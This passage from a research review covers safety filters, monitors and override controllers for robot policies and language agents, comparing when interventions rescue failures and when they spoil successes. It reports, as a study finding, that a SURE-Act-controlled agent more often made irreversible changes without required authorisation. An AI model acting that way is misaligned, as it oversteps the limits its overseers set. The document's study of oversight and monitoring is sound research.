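The two studies reached different conclusions about which algorithms benefit from training with a controller. Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO benefited more than SAC. But their SAC policies rarely docked under any variant, and the designers of the docking tasks had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind. When Haroon and colleagues tried PPO on the pendulum, it either settled on the shortest interval or kept triggering the controller. They suggest that algorithms that learn from stored experience learn more easily from rare, large penalties. The choice of reward may therefore explain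 much of the difference.

### SAFTER's training results

SAFTER (Cinun and Hu, October 2026) trains a four-legged robot's navigation policy while a filter checks that the robot can still stop safely. It uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic learns from the action the robot carried out, so it never attributes the result of the filter's correction to the action the filter rejected.

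SAFTER's actor update also accounts for the filter. Suppose the parcel robot is beside a wall and the filter allows it to steer at most 7 degrees left. Proposals of 10 and 12 degrees both produce a 7-degree turn, so the update does not push the actor to steer further left. A simpler method treats each extra degree proposed as an extra degree of movement. If the critic favours a sharper turn, that method trains the actor to propose turns that the filter will reject.

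On the training maps, SAFTER's final policies reached their goal in 95.1% of runs with the filter off and 99.7% with it on. Policies trained with a filter that checks only present safety, not whether the robot can still stop, did so in 76.6% and 90.1% of runs, respectively. SAFTER's policies therefore learned to avoid most obstacles by themselves, but the filter still reduced failures from 4.9% to 0.3%.

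Like SAFTER, two other published methods lost little when the researchers switched off their filters (0.5 and 1.5 percentage points), though both started from lower scores. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained without any filter. In a separate test of learning speed, plain SAC took about 5.9 million steps to reach a 90% success rate during training, compared with 4.1 million for SAFTER. SAFTER's high unaided score may be partly because the training maps are fairly easy to learn.

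Cinun and Hu also tested the policies in three simulated environments with new obstacle layouts. They varied whether the actor's update took account of the filter, and whether the policy paid a penalty for being corrected. The table shows success rates with the filter on:

| Actor's update | Penalty for corrections | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes account of the filter | Yes | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
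| Takes account of the filter | No | 95.6% | 94.4% | 76.2% |
| Ignores the filter | Yes | 89.8% | 41.6% | 6.2% |
| Ignores the filter | No | 76.8% | 9.0% | 2.0% |

The same filter ran in every case, so the differences must come from what the policies had learned. This is strong evidence that the way a policy learns from corrections affects how well it later works with the filter. It is weaker evidence about whether policies come to depend on the filter, because these tests never switched it off.

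The penalty helped a lot when the actor's update ignored the filter, perhaps because it was then the main signal against proposing unsafe actions. But when the update already accounted for the filter, removing the penalty improved results in the two less familiar environments. A policy that avoids every correction may rely too heavily on the routes it learned in training.

### Why the newer policies needed less help

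Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks. In spacecraft docking, the speed limit has little to do with the task reward until the final approach, so an unpenalised policy can fly too fast and let the controller slow it down. In a balancing task, staying safe and doing the task are almost the same thing. In Hamilton and colleagues' study, PPO policies trained with the same type of controller and no penalty became independent of it on the pendulum but not in two-dimensional docking. Haroon and colleagues used only balancing and hovering tasks, so their policies had less opportunity to become dependent on the controller.

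The larger penalty is another plausible explanation for their results, but it cannot explain SAFTER's, because SAFTER's penalty for corrections was small compared with the 30 points for reaching the goal or the 20 lost in a collision. SAFTER's results more likely come from updating the policy through the filter, together with using a filter that trains the policy to leave room to stop.

Both newer designs also give the policy information about the controller. Haroon and colleagues give their policy the override flag, and SAFTER's policy observes both its previous proposal and the command the filter sent. This should make it easier for the policy to learn which proposals lead to corrections. Neither study tested the policies without this information, so its effect is unknown.

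A policy that has become independent of the controller may depend on it again when conditions change. Haroon and colleagues made the pole-and-cart system 30% lighter without retraining the policy. The controller then took over on 14% of steps, and the average interval between commands fell by 37%. Training with randomly varied masses removed the problem with little loss of normal performance. SAFTER's test with the filter off used only the training maps, so it does not show whether the policy would remain as independent on new maps.

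## Robot tests of a policy after its actions were corrected

Most vision-language-action models learn from demonstrations that people record without a safety filter, so, unlike the policies in the training experiments above, they have not adapted to corrections before a filter first changes one of their actions. After a correction, they can finish the task only if they can continue from the state the filter puts them in.

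### A safety filter on a real robot arm

Huang and colleagues tested this on a Franka Panda arm with two tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer. In every run, an obstacle blocked the direct path to the goal. They used two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, and ran each condition 20 times.

The filter uses an object detector to find the obstacle in the camera image and a depth camera to measure its shape. It encloses the obstacle and the gripper in separate ellipsoids, and a barrier function keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

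For each task, the models learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations plus another 150 of one kind:

- In ordinary demonstrations, the arm takes the direct path, and any obstacles are out of the way.
- In varied demonstrations, there is no obstacle, but the arm takes a curved path or one shifted to the left or right.
- In avoidance demonstrations, an obstacle blocks the direct path, and the arm goes over it or round either side.

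The table shows how often the robot completed the task, whether or not it hit anything.

| Demonstrations | Filter | Sponge, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, π0.5 | Drawer, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 30% | 35% | 45% | 70% |
| Ordinary | On | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Varied | On | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoidance | On | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

With ordinary demonstrations, the robot hit the obstacle in every run without the filter and in none with it. The filter lowered task success in three of the four cases. On the sponge task, GR00T succeeded in eight runs with the filter and seven without. Huang and colleagues do not explain this exception.

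With 20 runs per condition, even the drop from 30% to 5% could plausibly be due to chance. But across all four cases, the filter cut successes from 36 to 18 out of 80 runs, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Unfamiliar states may not explain the whole loss. Without the filter, the robot could complete a task by pushing past the obstacle, and all of its successes included a collision. With the filter, it had to find a way around, which is harder even for a policy trained thoroughly on the surrounding area. The rate of collision-free success rose in every case, from zero without the filter to between 5% and 40% with it.

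More varied training helped considerably without adding any demonstrations. With obstacles of unfamiliar sizes, types and positions, varied and avoidance demonstrations both beat ordinary ones by at least 20 percentage points. On the sponge task, π0.5 still succeeded in 50% or 60% of trials with 50 additional varied or avoidance demonstrations instead of 150, compared with 5% for ordinary ones.

The benefit carried over between tasks. π0.5 closed the drawer in 65% of runs after training on 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary ones with the drawer, compared with 5% after training on ordinary demonstrations alone.

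Huang and colleagues then removed the filter from the π0.5 policies on the sponge task. Policies trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones. Those trained on avoidance did so in 65% and 35%, respectively. The filter was therefore still necessary even with better demonstrations.

The higher success rate in this test could partly reflect fewer corrections by the filter rather than a better ability to continue after them. The policy trained on varied paths did not hit the obstacle in 16 of 20 runs, although its additional demonstrations contained no obstacles. Its curved and shifted paths probably often went round the obstacle by luck, so the filter may have had little to correct in many runs. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the filter intervened, which would help to separate the two effects.

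### What the coverage proposition guarantees

Huang and colleagues support their choice of demonstrations with a short proof about coverage, which is how well the training data match the states a robot visits with the filter on. The proof shows that if the new demonstrations match those states better than the ordinary ones do, adding any number of them improves the coverage of the whole training set.

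Their measure of mismatch adds up the differences in probability over all states. It is 0 for a perfect match and 2 if the two sets of states do not overlap at all. Suppose the mismatch is 1.6 for ordinary demonstrations and 1.0 for varied ones. If three quarters of the training set is varied, its mismatch is at most

0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 1.15.

The evidence that the method works comes from the robot tests rather than the proposition. The proof does not establish that varied demonstrations are a better match, and the researchers did not measure either mismatch. The proof also assumes that the states visited with the filter on are fixed, although a retrained policy moves differently and so visits different states. Finally, a better match does not guarantee that the policy learns to finish the task from those states.

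### Braking along the intended path

A filter can avoid many unfamiliar states by changing only the robot's speed and leaving its path alone. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, developed this approach, called path-consistent safety filtering, for robots that work close to people. It works as follows:

1. The policy proposes a batch of movements, and the software turns them into one smooth motion that respects the robot's limits.
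2. Up to a thousand times a second, the filter plans a short stretch of this motion followed by a stop on the same path.
3. It calculates the space the robot could occupy until it has stopped, and the space a nearby person could reach in that time.
4. If the two spaces do not overlap, the robot continues. Otherwise, it carries out the last stop that passed the check.

For tasks that require contact, such as taking a block from someone's hand, the filter instead limits the robot's kinetic energy whenever contact is possible. The safety proof works like the one for predictive filters.

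The policy also has to handle pauses partway through a movement. On the real robot, Römer and colleagues gave it camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs are much the same whether the arm is paused or moving through the same position. When the robot starts again, the policy should therefore perform about as well as it would have without the pause, unless something else has moved in the meantime.

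In one test, a robot put red blocks into a box while a person took green blocks from the same table. The robot succeeded in 80% of 30 runs with the path-consistent braking filter, compared with 43% with a barrier-function filter. The barrier-function filter often pushed the arm away from the person and outside the area that the demonstrations covered. Without a filter, the policy succeeded in 77% of runs but broke the safety limits in every one.

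The robot tests also included handing over blocks and feeding, where the measured runs used a printed face rather than a person. Across all the real-robot tests, the average success rate was 79% without a filter and 80% with braking.

In simulation, the gap between the two kinds of filter was larger. Averaged over three tasks, the barrier filter succeeded in 4% of runs, while two versions of braking succeeded in 69% and 72%. With its original controller and no filter, the policy succeeded in 91%. Converting its commands into the smooth joint motions that braking requires reduced this to 70%, even with braking switched off. The conversion therefore accounted for nearly all of the complete system's loss of about 20 percentage points.

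Braking works well if the hazard soon goes away, as a person's hand usually does. If a box stands on the path, the robot stops in front of it and stays there until someone moves the box. Huang and colleagues raise this objection to braking. In their tests, the policies trained on ordinary demonstrations always drove into the obstacle, so a filter that only braked would probably have left the robot stuck in every run. Römer and colleagues designed their filter for moving obstacles and leave stationary ones to future work.

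Neither study compared the two approaches on both kinds of obstacle. A robot could perhaps brake first and detour only if the path stayed blocked. It would then enter unfamiliar states less often but would still need varied training for the detours.

### Resuming from a disturbed state

In the tests above, the policy had to continue from states that the filter's corrections helped create. Other tests measure recovery in general, starting mid-task after something has gone wrong for a different reason, usually the policy's own mistake. Their scores may not predict well how a policy performs after an override, because a careful controller should leave the robot in a better state than a failed grasp does.

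In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 states from two families of simulated tasks, LIBERO and RoboTwin, each taken from the point in a run where an error had become lasting. To test another policy from one of these states, they reset the simulator and replayed the recorded actions up to that point. The new policy starts with an empty history, so it has to infer from the scene what has already happened.

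On LIBERO, six policies completed 85% to 99% of tasks from the normal starting positions, but only 38% to 64% from the disturbed states. The policy with the best normal score, UnifoLM, fell from 98.8% to 48.0%, while π0.5 fell from 94.2% to 64.4%. A high score from normal starting positions is therefore a poor guide to how well a policy resumes from an unusual state.

The exact percentages depend on which states Li and colleagues selected. They kept only states from which four reference policies succeeded in 2 to 18 of 20 combined attempts, which removed the easiest and hardest cases.

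On RoboTwin, policies recovered from their own failures in only 15% to 20% of attempts, while the best alternative policy succeeded in 58% to 70%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because this part of the benchmark includes only states where the original policy had failed. But it shows that many of the failures were repairable, and that a controller can be useful even if it is no better than the policy overall.

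*LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 2,178 failures by how much the robot has to repair. The table averages the paper's results over six models and four groups of tasks.

| What the robot has to do | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Repeat the failed action | 33% |
| Adapt the action to a small change | 22% |
| Restore a displaced object first | 14% |
| Clear an obstruction elsewhere in the scene | 3% |

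Two models have identical scores in 7 of their 16 entries, which suggests a copying error, but the other four models show the same overall decline. If a controller knocks something over during an override, the policy is therefore unlikely to fix this afterwards. A release condition that checks only the robot's position would not detect the problem.

Recovery improved when the models executed fewer actions before observing the scene again. It also improved when they received the first image of the task alongside the current one, probably because the comparison helped them identify what had changed. Adding the first image raised the average score from 17.8% to 18.9% for GR00T N1.5 and from 23.0% to 26.8% for another model, OpenVLA-OFT. Liu and colleagues give OpenVLA-OFT's score without the first image as 20.8%, but the results in their table average 23.0%.

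Training on human demonstrations of recovery brought similar gains, to 21.2% and 25.4%, but hardly changed success on ordinary tasks. The models therefore learned something about the collected failures but did not become noticeably better at recovering from mistakes during normal operation.

### Thirty steps of help before the policy resumes

Li and colleagues also tested a temporary takeover. They trained a second version of π0.5 on other policies' successful recoveries from states where the original π0.5 usually failed. This version acted as the external controller for 30 steps before the original π0.5 resumed. They ran each procedure five times from each of 200 disturbed LIBERO states.

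| Procedure | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 continues alone | 64.4% |
| Controller acts for 30 steps, then π0.5 resumes | 71.2% |
| As above, but a monitor decides when to start | 75.5% |
| π0.5 starts from 30 steps earlier | 74.0% |
| Monitor decides when to go back 30 steps | 77.0% |

This is a direct test of handover, and the takeover helped on average, but the averages do not show how many runs it spoiled. The researchers also did not let the controller finish the tasks by itself, so it is unclear how much returning control after 30 steps reduced success. In a smaller test, a person took over from 50 disturbed states, kept control, and succeeded in 82% of them.

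Going back 30 steps worked slightly better than the takeover, but it relied on the simulator to restore the whole scene. A real robot can move its arm back, but doing so will not set a fallen bottle upright.

The monitor is a vision-language model that classifies each camera image. Its training labels mark every image from the disturbed state onwards as a reason to intervene. A monitor that reproduced these labels perfectly would have started every takeover immediately, so it would have made no difference. The real monitor must therefore have helped by delaying or skipping the takeover in some runs, probably because the policy seemed to be handling the disturbance. In a related test on RoboTwin, a monitor intervened in 76% of runs with one policy and 83% with another.

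### The cost of a late start

*Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that waiting can also be harmful for a policy that predicts an image of the near future and moves towards it. After a disturbance, the policy's new predictions may be unreliable. The paper's method therefore has the policy generate a series of images before the task begins, while the scene is still normal. After a disturbance, a separate program selects one of them as the goal for the next five batches of actions.

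The policy chooses the actions throughout, so this is a test of recovery rather than handover, but it provides evidence about the trigger. The researchers disturbed 120 simulated runs by moving the gripper, moving an object or tipping one over. They then delayed the start of recovery by a fixed number of steps.

| Delay | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.3% |
| 10 steps | 65.8% |
| 20 steps | 60.0% |
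| 30 steps | 61.7% |
| 40 steps | 58.3% |

The policy also succeeded in 58.3% of these runs without help, so a 40-step delay removed the entire benefit. The small rise at 30 steps is probably due to chance.

Success was also lower when the method had to detect the disturbance automatically. Across all four groups of tasks, success was 56.3% without the method and 74.0% when the method was given the exact time of the disturbance. When it had to estimate that time from the robot's movements and gripper, success was 64.4%, so imperfect timing eliminated more than half of the gain.

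These results are compatible with the benefit of Li and colleagues' monitor. Shin and colleagues delayed recovery in every run, even when the policy urgently needed help, whereas the monitor could react differently to each run.

Both the choice of goal and the timing affected success. The average success rate was 74.0% with goal images generated in advance and 62.3% with images of states the robot had already visited. Images of earlier states are familiar, but they cannot show the policy a later stage to aim for. On a real robot arm, the full method succeeded in 55 of 90 disturbed runs and did better than the unaided policy.

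### Dropped objects when control changes hands

In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied repeated switches between a language model and a robot policy. The model, GPT-6 Astra, could move the arms of a simulated two-armed robot itself or let the policy act for up to 300 steps (ten seconds) at a time.

Over 26 tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 46.7% of runs alone, and π0.5 succeeded in 41.4% alone. When the two shared control, they succeeded in 53.0%. InternW0-Δ succeeded in 49.2% of runs alone and 56.0% when it shared control with GPT-6 Astra. Sharing control therefore improved the overall success rate, but switching control also caused some failures.

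Many of these failures occurred when GPT-6 Astra took back control while the robot was holding something. The software then kept each gripper at its current width, and GPT-6 Astra's next command often moved one arm without including a command to keep the other arm's gripper closed. A gripper held at a fixed width may not press firmly enough to keep the object from slipping.

Yao and colleagues counted 338 such cases after π0.5 had been acting and 316 after InternW0-Δ. Within the next two commands, the robot lost its grip or GPT-6 Astra reported a problem in 17% of the π0.5 cases and 19% of the InternW0-Δ cases. At other times when GPT-6 Astra gave no command to an arm holding an object, the rates were 6.5% and 9.9%.

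These drops happen when the external controller takes over, not when the policy resumes. The cause resembles the outdated integrators and queued actions described earlier, because the new controller does not continue something the previous one was doing. Software could reduce the problem by keeping the gripper firmly closed until the new controller explicitly opens it.

When control switches in the other direction, the policy could repeat or undo a finished stage if the current scene is ambiguous. The policy always receives the instruction for the whole task, so GPT-6 Astra cannot direct it to a particular stage. π0.5 uses only the current observation, and InternW0-Δ adds two earlier images, so neither has a lasting record of which stages are finished.

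The switches can greatly reduce the success rate on a long task. In a shopping task, InternW0-Δ alone succeeded in 60% of runs, but the combination succeeded in only 5%. When the policy succeeds alone, it needs at least 4,161 of the 5,000 permitted steps, which leaves little time to pick up a dropped object. The combination's 19 failed runs included unsuccessful attempts to pass objects between the robot's hands, and all 19 ran out of time.

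Across all tasks, 49 runs that GPT-6 Astra had completed alone failed when it could also use InternW0-Δ. In 30 of these failures, the robot lost or misplaced an object while the policy was acting or just after GPT-6 Astra took back control.

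## Paired tests of whether an override helps more than it harms

An override can prevent some failures and cause others. Paired tests count these separately by running each starting situation with and without the controller.

### What the pairs show

Shen and colleagues tested RoboHarness-Zero this way in November 2026, with Xiaomi-Robotics-1 as the policy and GPT-6 Astra as the supervisor. The two runs in each pair started from the same simulator state, with the same random-number state for the policy and the same time limit. The test used 200 scenes covering 50 household tasks.

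| | Supervised run fails | Supervised run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone fails | 48 | 37 |
| Policy alone succeeds | 11 | 104 |

Supervision raised the number of successes from 115 to 141: 37 failures became successes, and 11 successes became failures. If supervision made no difference, the two kinds of change would be about equally common, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about twice in 10,000 experiments.

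Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The success rate rose by 13 percentage points, with a margin of error of ±6.5 points. If the same totals had come from two unrelated sets of scenes, the margin would have been about ±9.3 points, and reducing it to ±6.5 would have taken roughly twice as many runs.

### The break-even condition

Let b be the policy's success rate alone, r its retention and s the rescue rate. Out of all tasks, a fraction br are successes that survive supervision, and a fraction (1 − b)s are failures that supervision turns into successes. The supervised success rate is therefore

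S = br + (1 − b)s.

For Xiaomi-Robotics-1, b is 0.575, r is 104/115 ≈ 0.904 and s is 37/85 ≈ 0.435, which gives S = 0.705.

Supervision breaks even when the successes it loses, b(1 − r), equal the failures it rescues, (1 − b)s. It therefore needs a retention of at least

r = 1 − s(1 − b)/b.

This condition is hard to meet when the policy is already good. Suppose a policy completes 950 of 1,000 tasks alone. At a rescue rate of 43.5%, supervision saves about 22 of the 50 failures, so it must spoil no more than about 22 of the 950 successes, which means a retention rate of about 98%. For Xiaomi-Robotics-1, with the same rescue rate, 68% would have been enough.

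Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write the same condition as a minimum failure rate. Intervention helps only if the policy alone fails more often than

(1 − r)/(s + 1 − r).

With the figures for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, this is 18%. If retention and rescue stayed the same as the policy improved, supervision would start to do harm once the policy succeeded alone more than 82% of the time. But they may change, because a better policy may give the supervisor fewer reasons to interfere.

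An override can reduce the total number of successes even when it rescues a larger percentage of failures than the percentage of successes it spoils. Shen and colleagues also ran Xiaomi-Robotics-1 under Harness VLA, a competing system whose stored notes on each task came from work with a different policy. On 50 scenes, Harness VLA spoiled 13% of the policy's successes and rescued 15% of its failures. The number of successes fell from 30 to 29 because there were 30 successes to lose and only 20 failures to rescue.

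### How RoboHarness-Zero escalates and hands back

RoboHarness-Zero's rules are meant to keep retention high by minimizing interference. The policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, receives the whole task and keeps control by default. If it goes 120 steps without verified progress, the supervisor may reword the instruction at the supervisor's next check.

In one scene, the robot had to choose a tool for peeling a cucumber and put it on the cutting board. When its grasp stalled, the supervisor told it to place the green-handled peeler there. The robot delivered a knife instead, so the supervisor took over, guided the gripper to the peeler and returned control. The policy then finished the task.

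A takeover normally requires two physical failures at the same stage. A dropped object, an unsafe motion or a grasp of the wrong object can justify an earlier takeover, but repeated rewording alone never does.

The override horizon starts at 1.5 times the policy's typical time for the skill, or 500 steps (25 seconds) if that time hasn't been measured. The takeover ends early after 150 steps without progress, or if the robot drops something or moves unsafely. If the robot is already carrying an object securely to its destination, the supervisor can extend the takeover by 50 steps at a time, up to 200 steps in total.

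Before returning control, the supervisor positions the robot so that the target is visible and within reach. It keeps any held object in the gripper, gives the policy an instruction for the current stage, and checks progress again after a short period. These rules address several causes of failed handovers but, unlike the release test in Neural Simplex, do not predict what the policy will do next.

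The results varied with the type of task:

| Tasks | Successes alone | Successes supervised | Rescue rate | Retention | Break-even retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skills | 59 of 72 | 62 of 72 | 38.5% | 96.6% | 91.5% |
| Combinations seen in training | 35 of 64 | 45 of 64 | 58.6% | 80.0% | 51.4% |
| New combinations | 21 of 64 | 34 of 64 | 34.9% | 90.5% | 28.6% |

Just three more losses would have erased the gain on single skills. Erasing the gain on combinations would have taken many more, because the policy often fails at them without the override.

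With the same rules, four other policies each gained 8 to 10 percentage points on a subset of 50 scenes. Together they kept 58 of their 59 successes, mainly because the supervisor neither changed the instruction nor took over in 54 of those 58. It turned only 18 of their 141 failures into successes.

The main benefit of a better supervisor was a higher rescue rate. When GPT-6.1 Sol, using less reasoning effort, replaced GPT-6 Astra, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 126 scenes. Retention was almost unchanged at 89.6%, but the rescue rate fell to 27.1%.

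The main result may slightly overstate the gain from supervision, because Shen and colleagues decided to exclude a further 50 scenes after those scenes' outcomes were available. The supervised robot succeeded in 25 of them and the policy alone in 24. Including them reduces the overall gain from 13 to 10.8 percentage points.

### How much of the change is chance

A control repeated the original instruction every 160 steps, with no supervising model. It succeeded in 113 scenes, close to the policy's 115, but both succeeded in only 96 scenes. The control's other 17 successes were among the 85 scenes where the policy failed.

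Treated as a paired test, these results give a retention of 83% and a rescue rate of 20% for a system that makes no decisions. Repeating an instruction could have some effect, but much of this variation is probably chance, since small differences in timing or calculation can change the outcome of a simulated grasp.

The control reproduced 15 of the 37 gains, including nine of the ten in which GPT-6 Astra had only watched. The other 22 gains are better evidence for supervision, and 21 of them involved a new instruction or a takeover. The control also failed in all 11 scenes that the policy lost under supervision, so the supervisor may not have caused all of those losses. Running the unaided policy several times in each scene would give a more reliable baseline.

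### Why takeover runs failed more often

Runs with a takeover succeeded in only 20 of 65 cases, compared with 19 of 31 when the supervisor only reworded the instruction. This does not show that takeovers cause failure, because the supervisor takes over mainly when a run is already going badly. The paired results show how the policy did alone in the same scenes:

| Strongest intervention in the supervised run | Scenes | Successes alone | Successes supervised |
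|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 92 | 102 |
| New instruction | 31 | 9 | 19 |
| Takeover | 65 | 14 | 20 |

In the scenes with takeovers, the policy succeeded only 14 times without help. Takeovers coincided with 15 rescues and nine losses, a small net gain of six.

This also does not prove that takeovers help, because the groups depend on how each supervised run developed, and the supervisor had often reworded the instruction before it took over. A cleaner test would copy the simulation just before each takeover, then run one copy with the takeover and one without.

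Some of the losses have identifiable causes. In three, the robot missed a corrective grasp and the takeover software then kept the gripper closed, so the robot could not try again. In two others, the first takeover used about half of the available steps. One may have begun with a false alarm, when the supervisor told the robot to fetch a spatula that it was already using to stir corn. Shen and colleagues found no confirmed case in which a takeover damaged the scene.

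They also followed 35 first interventions that came immediately after a recorded error. The robot later completed the affected stage in 20 cases and failed in 13, and the outcome was unclear in two. In five of the failures, the policy could not find or select its target after the handoff, so it evidently had a poor chance of success from the handover state. Safety rules blocked a retry or handoff in six other failures, and the robot did not recover a dropped object in the remaining two.

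### Interrupting language agents

Vasudev and colleagues studied language-model agents that answer questions and carry out simulated household tasks. A small model, the critic, estimates how likely the agent is to fail. If the estimate is high enough, the system either undoes the agent's last action and lets it try again, or adds a warning. The agent still chooses its own next action, so this intervention is milder than an override.

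Given one failing and one successful case, the critic ranked them correctly about 94% of the time. Yet undoing actions reduced the agent MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on a set of questions from 64% to 38%. Another agent, GLM-4.7, stayed at 70% with the same intervention. Interventions helped on the household tasks, where the agents nearly always failed, but by at most 2.8 percentage points.

All the observed losses on the questions came from interruptions in an agent's first two steps, often when it already had the right answer. Even a critic that predicted failures perfectly and intervened only in those runs would have added just 4 to 8 points, because the agents often failed after the correction too.

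Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring the rescue and loss rates on 50 to 100 tasks before using a critic. That would be too few for a strong agent. One that succeeds 95% of the time would fail only two or three of 50 tasks, not nearly enough to estimate a rescue rate.

### SURE-Act and its stopping rule

SURE-Act, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, does override the agent's choice. Its controller predicts the success, cost and risk of each permitted kind of action. For one turn, it restricts the agent to the best kind and lets the agent fill in the details.

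The controller learned from the outcomes of single overrides, after which the agent made its own choices. When the controller intervened throughout the task, it overrode 93% of decisions, and the agent's average score fell by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the rule that returns control to the agent after three identical choices in a row, the controller overrode 23% of decisions, and the average score rose by 0.034.

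This rule does the opposite of a dwell time because it limits how long a repetitive controller stays active. The controller hands over control before carrying out the third choice. The override has no fixed horizon, so a controller that kept changing its choice could in principle stay active until the end.

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of identical choices. The familiar tasks in the table come from the 82 families of related tasks used to develop the method, but each controller was tested on families left out of its training. The new tasks come from 89 other families.

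| Identical choices before release | Decisions overridden, familiar tasks | Change in score, familiar tasks | Decisions overridden, new tasks | Change in score, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | +0.038 | 10% | +0.036 |
| 3 | 19% | +0.036 | 20% | +0.023 |
| 4 | 31% | +0.035 | 32% | +0.004 |
| 5 | 44% | +0.012 | 42% | −0.007 |

Scores were generally lower when the controller overrode the policy more often, especially on new tasks. Across nine methods of deciding when to override, the correlation between override rate and score was −0.77. The methods also differed in other ways, so override rate may not explain the whole difference in scores.

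The evidence that SURE-Act improves the agent is weaker than the evidence that constant intervention harms it. When the researchers allowed for similarities between tasks in the same family, the interval for SURE-Act's gain ran from −0.019 to 0.080 on familiar tasks and from −0.021 to 0.066 on new ones. Constant intervention lowered the score on new tasks by 0.191.

Critical errors, such as making an irreversible change without the required authorisation, also became more common with SURE-Act. They rose by about 2.2 per 100 runs on familiar tasks and 0.4 per 100 on new ones. A run with a critical error scores zero, so SURE-Act's average rose only because the agent completed enough additional work in other runs. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the result as an improvement in competence, not safety.

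It is also unclear how much the learned controller contributes. In one experiment, it scored 0.020 higher than a schedule that overrode about as many decisions but always imposed the same kind of action. In a repeat, it scored 0.014 higher, and both intervals included zero. In a separate test on the new tasks, its choices were no better on average than always using the best single kind of action. The limit on interventions may therefore matter more than how well the controller chooses them.

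### When an alarm is worth acting on

A failure alarm predicts what will happen if the policy continues, but deciding whether to intervene also requires predicting what will happen if the controller takes over.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested language agents on simulated household tasks. They returned to the same point in a run and compared letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. At points where the predicted failure risk was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. The risk score could not distinguish these two groups, because the agents in both were likely to fail.

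They then trained the same kind of predictor on the results of handing over instead of on the agent's failures. This reduced the average shortfall from the best option from 0.51 to 0.09. In a further test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 served as the expert:

| Rule for handing over | Tasks handed over | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| High predicted risk of failure | 48% | 37% |
| Trained on the results of handing over | 35% | 45% |
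| Always | 100% | 40% |

GPT-5.4 kept control after a handover, so the experiment did not test whether the original agent could resume. Part of the improvement may come from better decisions about when to quit, which save steps and avoid the penalty for failure.

### Branching from saved states in RESCUE

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues applied a similar method to robot policies in *RESCUE* (October 2026). They ran OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on simulated manipulation tasks, saving the complete state of the robot, the scene and the policy every 8 or 10 steps. They then ran 128,340 continuations from these saved states. As a check, they replayed 3,000 saved states, and every replay reproduced the original motion exactly.

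Each continuation either let the policy carry on or began with a short scripted override. The script froze the arm, lowered and opened the gripper if it might be holding something, then pulled the arm back. The policy resumed after 20 or 30 steps. A state counted as rescuable if the chance of finishing the task in the remaining time was at least 50% by a cautious estimate.

OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on the main set of tasks. Only 14 of these failures contained a state that was rescuable by letting the policy continue, but 34 contained one that was rescuable when the scripted override was also available. In the other 32, neither option was good enough at any point.

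The same script did not help every policy. For π0.5, 25 of 55 failures contained a rescuable state with or without the script. For two versions of OpenVLA-OFT that the researchers had weakened by adding noise to their movements, the script reduced the number from 50 to 43 of 51 failures in one version and from 51 to 41 of 87 in the other. Whether a robot can still finish its task therefore depends on the override, the policy and the state.

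One monitor raises an alarm when the gripper has hardly moved for some time. It detected 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, but on average not until step 133 of 220. The last state from which the scripted override could rescue the task came at a median of step 64. Some failures included states from which the policy could have recovered alone. In those failures, more than half of each monitor's alarms came after the last such state.

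For OpenVLA-OFT, an alarm at a random time would also have been late in about 73% of rescuable failures, because the opportunity for rescue often ends early. Late alarms therefore do not necessarily mean that the monitors are bad at detecting when to intervene.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated when it is worth stopping a run and resetting the scene to try again. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and that of a typical successful run at 0.1. A failed run ends in a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only time. A false alarm interrupts a run that would have succeeded, which adds a reset and another attempt.

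For OpenVLA-OFT, a perfect detector that stopped every failure at the first step would save about 0.23 per failure. A needless reset costs about 1.24. The policy fails in 13.7% of runs, which is 0.159 failures for each success, so the detector breaks even when it interrupts a fraction

0.159 × 0.23/1.24 ≈ 0.029

of the successful runs. The affordable false-alarm rate is therefore about 3%, and for π0.5 it is between 2.0% and 2.4%. The real monitor detected failures later and missed some, so it could afford only 1.0% with OpenVLA-OFT. It actually interrupted 7.25% of successful runs.

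Using the scripted override instead of a reset reduced the extra penalty from acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13. For the two strong policies, however, the researchers could not show that any real monitor was better than never intervening. Some monitors did help a weakened policy that failed in 34% of runs, as the break-even condition would suggest.

The same monitors had scored better on the usual measures of accuracy in 61 of 75 comparisons, partly because every failure in the study was a timeout. A program that just counted the steps in each run could separate failures from successes perfectly, but only once it was too late to help.

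False-alarm rates can also change when conditions do. A monitor the researchers had tuned to interrupt 5% of OpenVLA-OFT's successful runs interrupted 26.5% of successful runs in the final test. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, found a related problem with a detector trained on runs with a partly blocked camera view. It ranked the steps before a failure above other steps 97% of the time, but 69% of the time when the camera shook instead.

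### Early prediction without reliable correction

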